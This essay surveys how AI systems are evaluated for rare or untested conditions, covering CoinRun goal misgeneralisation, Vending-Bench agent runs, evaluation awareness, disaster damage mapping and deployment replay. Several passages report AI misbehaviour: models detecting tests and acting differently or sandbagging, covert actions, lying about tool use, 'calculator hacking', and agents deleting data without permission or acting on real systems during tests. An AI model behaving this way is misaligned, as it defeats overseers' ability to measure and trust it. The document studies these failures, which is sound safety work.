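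Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot rely on a memorised route. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

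In training, the agent earned the same reward for going right as for going to the coin. The reward therefore didn't specify which goal the agent should learn, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

A success rate can hide the fault, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a baseline agent got the coin 55.5 percent of the time and a normally trained agent about 59 percent, a difference of only 3.63 percentage points. The paper suggests that this gap may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59 percent figure might think that the agent was looking for the coin and sometimes failing to reach it.

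More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. A maze game required more variation. Agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that corner until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area. In all these games, the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate, but developers of a general-purpose model may face many such pairs that nobody has thought of.

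An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the intended goal as a goal in itself. In another of the team's games, agents earned reward for opening chests and trained in levels where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, the agents routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

The ​claim that the CoinRun agent's goal is to go right is a hypothesis about its behaviour. The agent might instead have been heading for a tall wall, and the researchers ran further experiments before they favoured the first explanation. Under their formal definition, an agent is pursuing the wrong goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its path is more probable under a mixture of reward-seeking agents than under a mixture of policies that optimise nothing. They could compute these probabilities only in a small grid world, so in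 larger systems people have to judge by eye whether an agent has lost its skill or is pursuing the wrong goal. The difference matters because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skill to do much more harm.

### Does difficulty predict failure?

Language models can fail easy tasks even when they pass much harder ones, whereas we expect a person who can solve university mathematics to manage school arithmetic. Users therefore can't rely on a model just by keeping to tasks well below the hardest ones it has passed. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography questions. The models failed more often on tasks that people find harder, but there was no level of difficulty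 at which users could trust them to be right. The larger models, which developers had also tuned to follow instructions, avoided fewer questions than earlier ones and more often gave answers that looked sensible but were wrong.

*Before We Trust Them*, a small study by Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), found a less regular pattern in later models. In one task, the models had to draw a path around obstacles on a grid of symbols. In another, they were given a list of turns and had to say which way a character would end up facing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in 100 attempts at each level.

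| Model | Map: easy | Map: normal | Map: hard | Turns: easy | Turns: normal | Turns: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 82 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 93 | 73 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 66 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 72 | 42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 51 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse as the turns became harder, and they failed completely on maps above the easy level. The two newer models sometimes did worse on easier tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on the easiest map, and GPT-5 made more mistakes on the normal list of turns than on the hard one.

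The researchers repeated the same map or prompt 100 times, so one unusual item could have caused any of these reversals. The study is therefore weak evidence about averages over many tasks, where difficulty still helps predict failure. It does show that a user can't safely infer success on a particular easy task from success on a harder one. Newer models have since replaced all five, and larger studies would be needed to show whether the success of current models follows difficulty more consistently.

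### Long unsupervised runs

A long job can be difficult even if each step is easy. Suppose an agent makes a mistake it cannot recover from once in every 1,000 messages, on average. It would complete a 100-message test about 90 percent of the time, but a 2,000-message job only about 14 percent of the time. An agent that makes such a mistake once in every 10,000 messages would complete the test about 99 percent of the time and the job about 82 percent of the time. The gap between the two agents is therefore about 9 percentage points on the test and 68 on the job.

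*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents by having them run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with 500 dollars, pays a daily fee of 2 dollars, and must find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the earnings. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The score is the agent's net worth at the end.

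Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, averaged 2,218 dollars over five runs, compared with 844 dollars for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with 476 dollars, less than it started with. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 907 dollars and also had a run without a single sale. With only one human run, the study cannot show how much people's results vary.

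In the shortest Claude run, the model assumed an order had arrived before it had, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. At that point it only needed to wait for the delivery. It also misread the rules and concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. It wrote increasingly urgent emails to executives who did not exist and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

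Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between the agents' failures and the moment their histories exceeded the 30,000 tokens they could see, so forgetting may not explain the failures. Another possible cause is that an agent's messages become part of its later input, as a weather model's output does in a long forecast. After its first false assumption, the Claude model was working from a history full of emergencies, which few developers would think to include in a test. The experiment was not designed to isolate this cause.

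These models are now old, and newer benchmarks are longer and more complicated. *AutoVend* (2026) reports that Vending-Bench 2 extended the task to a simulated year, that its Arena version added competing agents, and that benchmarks from 2026 cover online shops, a supermarket and other businesses. It also notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) puts agents in charge of a simulated company's finances under uncertainty. The human participants survived every run and scored 152.2 million dollars. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, survived 80 percent of its runs and scored 78.8 million. It scored 4.9 times as much as a 397-billion-parameter model from the same family, which is about 44 times its size, so a developer could not have predicted the ranking from size. The paper averages over five runs, so the best model presumably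 survived four of them, and five runs are too few to estimate a survival rate precisely.

Long tests are scarce because they are expensive to build and run. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, reported in May 2026 that only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. It considers measurements beyond that length unreliable. An agent with a 55 percent chance of completing each of those five tasks would have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing all five on the first attempt. A perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that a company could leave the agent alone for a month.

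### Models that can recognise a test

A language model may be able to tell from the prompt that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Its recognition of a test, whether stated or inferred, is called evaluation awareness. For models that drive cars or forecast weather, information about being tested has no obvious use.

The effect on test results is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a model recognises a share a of test cases as tests and mistakes a share b of real cases for tests. Its failure rate is u when it takes a case for a test and v when it does not. Then

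failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (a − b)(v − u)

Suppose a model classifies 80 percent of tests and 10 percent of real uses as tests. If it fails in 0.1 percent of the cases it classifies as tests and 2 percent of the others, testers will observe a failure rate of 0.48 percent, while users will experience 1.81 percent. Running ten times as many tests would measure the 0.48 percent more precisely without bringing it any closer to 1.81 percent. The gap disappears if the model cannot tell tests from real use, or if classifying a case as a test does not change how often it fails.

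There is good evidence that models can often tell tests from real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 20 to 80 percent across its training. The two sets of figures come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly.

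Counting such remarks can miss models that recognise a test without mentioning it, so Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

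Some of this may come from the makeup of the collection. Chats made up 76 percent of the evaluation transcripts but only 56 percent of the real ones, so a rule that called every chat a test would score about 0.60, though the models scored much higher. The scores also depended on which model had produced a real transcript, and the researchers partly corrected for this. A larger limitation is that the researchers measured what models can do when asked, which may differ from what models do unprompted during a task.

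*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines models' internal signals instead of asking the models whether they are being tested. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on these signals, could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that they use it.

It is less clear whether awareness changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the evidence. In some experiments, researchers altered a model's internal signals of being tested. This changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In the work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often the model took covert actions. But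 a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models found that awareness had at most small effects on their answers. In the formula, a − b is often well above zero, while v − u depends on the model and the behaviour.

A model can also look worse in a test than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences, or may deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities. Tests of extreme events may be especially easy to recognise. Messages about a collapsed bridge and a failed phone network are rare in ordinary use, so the subject alone may suggest a test. But such a message could be real during an earthquake, when mistaking it for a test would matter most.

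Testers can also fail to keep tests separate from real use. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted on the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

### Advice and decisions in emergencies

Few studies test language models in conditions close to a real disaster, and deciding what counts as good advice is hard. *RESPONSE* (Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from older models with answers from members of the public. One question was what to prioritise immediately after a river flood disrupted transport. GPT-4 recommended moving to higher ground and avoiding the water. The human reference answer was to announce the flooding, and the evaluation rated GPT-4's answer as less useful. A low score on such a test may reflect a different reading of the question more than bad advice.

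A competing goal can lead a model to choose wrongly even when the right answer is clear. Han and colleagues described a burning building and asked five models which of four directions to take. In a simple version, all five always chose the exit. When the researchers added that important thesis materials were in the building, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still chose the exit every time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 67 of 100 attempts. In 32 it sent the user towards the materials, and in one to a server room that the description had not mentioned. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, but nobody outside Google knows enough about the model's training to confirm it, and the result comes from a single prompt.

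Fadurudeen turned the Tucson incident into a more systematic test. He recorded real US weather alerts over four days in October 2026 and built 69 cases with an active alert (13 of them for floods) and 32 without one. He gave the cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6, varying the information and instructions. An answer counted as false reassurance if it denied that there was an alert or a hazard.

| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Alarm when there was no alert |
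|---|---|---|
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 37.7% (26 of 69) | 96.9% |
| No alerts, told to disclose that it could not see them | 44.9% (31 of 69) | 100% |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0% (0 of 69) | 87.5% |
| Alerts, full assistant prompt | 0% (0 of 66) | 0% |

Without access to alerts, the model often described calm conditions while a warning was in force. Telling it to disclose that it lacked access did not help, as the difference between 37.7 and 44.9 percent could easily be chance. Access to the alerts removed false reassurance, but with a neutral prompt the model still raised some alarm on most quiet days. The full prompt told the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. A further experiment showed that this instruction accounted for part of the improvement.

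Fadurudeen, who built the assistant, was also the only person who judged whether its answers gave false reassurance. He first labelled 9.1 percent of the full assistant's answers as false reassurance, then wrote more detailed categories, under which the figure fell to zero. He discloses this and points out that the new categories moved answers in both directions. The recording computer was asleep for 77 percent of the four days, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, such as flash flood and tornado warnings. No alert in the set had the highest severity.

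The zero also depends on a working connection to the alert service, which a disaster like Hurricane Helene can cut. If an assistant loses its alert feed and treats the missing data as an absence of alerts, it will perform as in the first row of the table, or worse, because it now has instructions to say that there are no alerts.

*AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on five wildfire tasks. One was to predict how many people would be assigned to a fire the next day, using 300 cases from past fires. Repeating the current day's number gave an average error of 14.6 percent of the fire's average staffing. None of the six main models beat this rule, and on their own they had errors between 15.7 and 19.3 percent.

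Five of the six models became less accurate when they were given up to six similar days from earlier fires, along with the outcomes. Two open-weight models copied the median change from those examples in 284 and 259 of the 300 cases. A better way of choosing the examples removed most of the harm for the other four models but still gave them no clear advantage. By contrast, a tool for searching a database of fire records raised accuracy on factual questions from at most 16 percent to at least 88 percent. The models made better use of information that contained the answer than of past cases they had to weigh against the present one.

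Repeating today's number works well on average because staffing usually changes slowly, but it is always wrong when a fire suddenly grows and the number of people has to double. Those are the days an incident commander would most want to foresee, and the averages do not show whether the models did better or worse than this rule on them.

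## How can failures in untested conditions be anticipated?

Developers have no results from an untested condition to check their predictions against. They have to predict how the system will behave from other evidence, such as a diagram of the system, records of earlier disasters, ordinary test scores or logs of ordinary use, and assume that this evidence is relevant to the new condition.

### Hazard analysis

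Engineers can look for dangerous conditions by analysis before a car is driven. ISO 21448, the car-industry standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), deals with dangers that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but cannot see through smoke. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The aim is to shrink the area that is both unknown and hazardous.

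Engineers evaluate the risk of known scenarios one by one, but they have to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area of scenarios represents how many it contains, not their risk. Discovering a hundred rare, mild scenarios may therefore improve safety less than discovering one common, deadly one. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), neither ISO 21448 nor the older standard it builds on defines the central term "hazardous behavior", so a company has some freedom to decide whether a car waiting in a traffic lane counts.

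ISO 21448 suggests finding the conditions that trigger such behaviour with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works correctly. A team could apply it, for example, to a driverless car during a wildfire evacuation.

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is that people die because they cannot get out, and one hazard is a car blocking an evacuation route. Next, the team draws a diagram of who controls what. Fire officials close roads, remote staff advise the car, and the car's software steers and brakes. The diagram also shows the information each of them relies on, such as camera images, maps and messages over the mobile network. The team then takes each command in the diagram and asks how it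 could be unsafe. For the command to stop, the answers might be:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example in the evacuation |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The car drives towards the fire because its map does not show the closure |
| Given when it causes harm | The car stops in the only lane leading out of town |
| Given too early or too late | The car stops only once it is deep in the smoke |
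| Ended too soon or kept up too long | The car waits for advice after the smoke has cleared |

Finally, the team asks what could cause each of these. Smoke may lower the software's confidence in what the camera shows, which triggers a fallback that stops the car and requests advice. If the fire has also burned the nearest mobile mast, the request never arrives and the car stays where it is, even though the camera, software and fallback have all worked as designed. Once the team has recorded this scenario, engineers can make the car leave the lane before it stops or test what it does in smoke without a connection.

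The same exercise could plausibly have found the problem in the San Francisco blackout. A control diagram of the fleet would have shown one remote team answering every car, and an analyst who asked when those answers might come too late would soon have thought of a large power cut. That is easier to see in hindsight, because a full analysis may produce hundreds of scenarios, most of which never occur, and STPA gives no probabilities for ranking them. It also relies on a diagram that includes the right parts and on analysts who think of the right causes. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2024) applies STPA to an automated driving example, criticises parts of its theory and proposes additions to the method.

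### Holding back whole disasters

Developers can also test how a model might handle a new disaster by training it on some past disasters and testing it on one they left out, much as researchers removed strong cyclones from a weather model's training data. This approach works well for models that map damage from satellite images. These models compare pictures from before and after a disaster and mark the damaged buildings, so that rescuers know where to go.

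Most of this work uses xBD, a collection of images from 19 disasters that labels every building on a four-level damage scale. For years, the usual tests on it did not hold back whole disasters from training. *RescueNet* (2020), an early damage-mapping model, used about a tenth of one part of the images for validation, drawn from all the disasters in that part. xBD's original split has a similar weakness. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) notes that every disaster in the test set also has images in the training set.

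Randomly splitting data into training and test sets can hide a failure. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of buildings from a hurricane that damaged 80 percent of them and a flood that damaged 5 percent. A model learns only to tell the two disasters apart, perhaps by the colour of the ground, and labels every building in the hurricane damaged and every building in the flood intact. On the test set it scores (80 + 95) / 2 = 87.5 percent without having learned what damage looks like. In a third disaster that damaged half the buildings, it scores 50 percent if it gives them all the same label.

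Nearby images cause a related problem because they share the same light, camera angle and building style. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) warns that this leakage can inflate reported accuracy, and recommends that each region-disaster pair appear in only one part of the data. That rule may be too lenient for xBD. The 2024 baseline paper found that several disasters in xBD overlap on the map, so it kept neighbouring disasters in the same part of the data.

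Accuracy falls when the disaster is new. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) reports an overall score of 78.1 out of 100 for its baseline model on the xBD dataset. The performance of models trained on xBD dropped "significantly" on separate datasets from floods in Pakistan, Hurricane Ida and an earthquake in Turkey. Models trained only on the Pakistan floods generalised even less well, as one would expect from a less varied training set. Changes to the model and its training recovered part of the loss.

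Researchers disagree about how much data to hold out of training. The 2024 baseline paper kept at least one disaster of each type in training, on the grounds that testing a model on wildfires makes little sense if it has never seen one. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) removed every tornado from its main training data and then tested on the tornado that hit Joplin, Missouri. This stricter test is more relevant to someone preparing for an unprecedented event. However, the 2026 method sets aside 80 percent of the new disaster's data for adapting the model, so its results apply to a team that already has images of the damage. A model that had to work on the first image might do worse.

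A model's performance on a disaster withheld from training is good evidence of how it will perform on the next one only if both disasters differ from the training data in similar ways. Developers also have few disasters to withhold, since xBD's 11,034 pairs of images come from only 19 events. Suppose a model did well on all 19 when each was withheld in turn. Even if future disasters were random draws from the same pool, the model's failure rate on them could still be as high as about 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

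### Predicting accuracy from ordinary accuracy

A developer with a new model may want to estimate its accuracy in a new condition without labelling fresh data each time. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that ordinary test scores often make this possible. They tested a wide range of models on both ordinary and shifted data. Models that were more accurate on the ordinary data were also more accurate on the shifted data, and the relationship was close enough to a straight line that one score predicted the other well. This held for new versions of standard photograph collections, satellite images and wildlife pictures, and across different kinds of model, training set sizes and lengths of training.

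A model can fall on the line and still lose a lot of accuracy. If the line passes through 90 percent on ordinary data and 65 percent on shifted data, researchers should expect a model that scores 90 percent on ordinary data to lose 25 points on shifted data. To draw the line, they need correct answers from the new condition to score several older models, so the method cannot estimate accuracy in a kind of disaster that has never occurred.

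*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) removes the need for correct answers. It measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which anyone can count without knowing who is right. When accuracy follows a line, agreement between neural networks tends to follow nearly the same one. Suppose pairs of models that agree on 90 percent of ordinary images agree on 70 percent of images from a flood, and pairs that agree on 80 percent agree on 55 percent. The line through these points is

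flood score = 1.5 × ordinary score − 65

A model with 86 percent ordinary accuracy would then have an estimated flood accuracy of 1.5 × 86 − 65 = 64 percent. (In practice, researchers rescale the percentages before fitting the line.) If the agreement scores do not fall on a line, developers have reason to distrust the estimate. The method requires unlabelled images from the flood, so developers can use it in the flood's first hours but not beforehand.

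Models can share a mistake, so high agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. The line also helps little with models whose ordinary scores are nearly equal, such as D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50. A line fitted to models scoring between 50 and 90 percent can predict the large differences among them well and still be useless for choosing between two models that both score 76 percent.

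In some conditions, accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy after a shift follow no clear line. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially damaged photographs and for tissue samples in a medical dataset. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relationship can even reverse, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift. Wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, are enough to cause this. To fit a mislabelled example, a model has to rely on details unrelated to the right answer. This may do little harm on ordinary data, but if those details change in the new condition, the model's answers change too. For a simple linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues proved that the resulting error must be large under certain conditions.

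Researchers have observed the line in many shifts, but a developer has to assume that it holds in the next one. Data collected during a disaster give some reason to doubt that assumption, because people label them in a hurry and many irrelevant details change at once.

### Predicting success from the demands of a task

Average accuracy gives little information about any one question. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition. That figure alone gives the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest. Their method instead compares what each task demands with what the model can do.

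The researchers wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven measure cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five measure knowledge of different fields. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how much material it contains. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales. Testing another model on the questions shows the level at which it starts to fail on each scale, which gives a profile of its abilities. In the paper's simplest illustration, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given a task that requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system would be expected to fail because its second ability is too low, and its high third ability does not make up for this.

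The scale for quantity of material measures a task's length separately from its difficulty. Ten simple additions demand no more mathematical skill than one, but a model that gets each addition right 95 percent of the time gets all ten right only about 60 percent of the time.

To make predictions, the researchers trained a second program on the demand levels and the results of 15 language models. According to the paper, this program predicted individual successes and failures better than programs that worked directly from the question text, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data. This is encouraging for unfamiliar tasks, because a new task may have a familiar combination of demands. However, all the unfamiliar tasks were benchmark questions, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

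The method assumes that the scales include whatever makes the new task hard. A wildfire question may need more knowledge of geography and more reasoning than usual, and the scales can measure both. But the Tucson weather assistant failed when asked whether a flood warning was in force. That question needs almost no reasoning, and the assistant failed because it had no access to the alerts, which a profile of the model's abilities would not have predicted.

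### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Some failures are so rare that a test of normal size contains none. Engineers who design dams and sea walls use a branch of statistics called extreme value theory to estimate how rare such events are from the largest values on record. Suppose a river rises above 3 metres on one day in 10, above 4 metres on one day in 100, and above 5 metres on one day in 1,000. Each level is ten times rarer than the one a metre below it, so we can estimate that the river will pass 6 metres on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, even if nobody has ever seen it that high.

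The theory explains why such patterns are common. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample behave in one of three ways. They approach a ceiling, become rarer at a roughly steady rate as in the river example, or become rarer so slowly that enormous values stay possible. It is hard to know which applies, and whether the same process continues beyond the record. If a dam upstream gives way when the water reaches 5.5 metres, the estimate for 6 metres is wrong, and no one could tell from the earlier readings.

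Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to harmful answers in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a request it refused in a test may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the elicitation probability, p. A test with no harmful answers can still provide a value of p for every request, and the highest values show how the risk grows as more people use the model.

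The researchers convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then assume that, among the riskiest requests, the share S of requests that exceed a given score follows

ln S = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the expected score of the riskiest of n requests. Each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent of p by the same factor. For example, if the riskiest request in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by a third again gives 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2 percent, for the riskiest in 10,000, and repeating the step gives about 1.7 percent for the riskiest in 100,000.

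Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models. They fitted it to between 100 and 1,000 requests and forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

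The method did better at forecasting how common risky requests would be. When it forecast how many requests would have a chance of producing a harmful answer above some threshold, such as 50 percent, it was typically off by a factor of 6 or 7, while the bell curve was off by a factor of thousands. Many small risks can also add up to a large one. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

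Measuring very small values of p by repetition takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needed 10 to 20 times fewer. It alters a model's internal signals so that the model produces harmful answers more often, then corrects for the change. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 10 percent of the time and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give it, the original's probability is 0.01 percent. With 500 samples, the method could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 answers from the original model would include no harmful ones about 95 percent of the time.

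The same study shows that trying each request only once can miss most failures. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when judged only on its most likely answer to each. After 10,000 attempts per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, and only in the number of requests. They drew the test requests and the later requests from the same distribution, and state that they did not study distribution shift. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A forecast based on ordinary weeks may therefore be reasonable for a busier ordinary week but badly wrong for a week when millions of people ask about an earthquake.

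### Replaying real conversations

A developer can test a new model on conversations that people had with the old one, instead of writing test questions. Researchers at OpenAI described these "production evaluations" in December 2025, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues developed them into a forecasting method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They take a random sample of past conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed, and another model counts the known kinds. After release, the researchers measure the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use and compare the results with the forecast.

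They tested the method on GPT-5.4 with 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, but had updated the method after the model's release. The table shows four of the results in cases per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
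|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, for one release, simulated deployment correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would fall, but that tripled too, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The median error across this and earlier releases was a factor of 1.5.

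A forecaster could also have assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. Replay was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was not better overall. Williams and colleagues stress that it was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the ones a developer most needs to foresee. However, nobody knows in advance which rates will change, so a developer cannot use this result to decide which forecasts to trust.

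Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as how tools respond, rather than from changes in what people asked. With a perfect copy of the setting, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Replay also reduces evaluation awareness, since GPT-5.2 labelled about 5 percent of both real and replayed conversations as tests.

OpenAI now uses replay before releasing models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed its staff's coding work and predicted an increase in actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. It saw an increase of similar size when it monitored internal use. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method. For GPT-6 Astra, it replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reported about half as many flags for serious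 misbehaviour as for Sol.

Replay relies on future conversations resembling past ones, and Williams and colleagues note that world events, among other things, can change them. It also misses rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of never appearing in a replay of one million. A developer could partly make up for this by replaying mainly conversations from past floods and earthquakes, then correcting for their share of normal use. Williams and colleagues suggest such oversampling for rare failures in general, but it cannot supply conversations about a kind of disaster that no user has yet been through.

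### New mechanisms and known rates

The methods differ most in whether they can find kinds of failure nobody had thought of. Hazard analysis can find them without any data from the new condition, because analysts reason from how the system works. Automated searches in simulators can also find them, but only within what the simulator represents. Testing on a disaster withheld from the training data may expose an unexpected failure, but someone still has to examine the mistakes to learn the cause. The audit in OpenAI's replay method can find new misbehaviour if ordinary conversations trigger it. In a retrospective check, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, but this is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour.

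Accuracy lines and extreme value theory estimate how often or how badly a system will fail at something its developers already measure. The demand scales can explain a failure on a new task, but only as a shortage of one of the listed abilities.

In the earlier example of a fleet that averages one request for help an hour, an operator who extrapolated from ordinary days would expect an hour with ten or more requests about once in a thousand years, but a single blackout can produce hundreds of requests.

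Jones and colleagues note that a deliberate search for bad behaviour can turn up failures too rare ever to matter in use, and can miss real ones if it is aimed at the wrong place. A list of scenarios from a hazard analysis has both problems. But once the list includes a city-wide blackout, an operator can estimate how often one is likely to happen and whether its remote staff could cope.

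## How much can real-world testing show about rare events?

Testers can measure how often a system fails by running it in real conditions and counting the failures. This avoids many of the assumptions behind forecasts made from indirect evidence, but it takes a very long time when failures are rare.

### The rule of three

A test without a single failure does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails in a share p of independent trials, its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 percent:

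(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three implies that after 300 trials without failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report was published, Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a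 comparable test for injuries requires fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

The required distance is shortest when there are no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, requires data on about 96 deaths. Cars as safe as human drivers would have to travel 8.8 billion miles to produce that many, which would take the same fleet about 400 years, and cars ten times safer would have to travel ten times as far.

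### Failure rates too low to test

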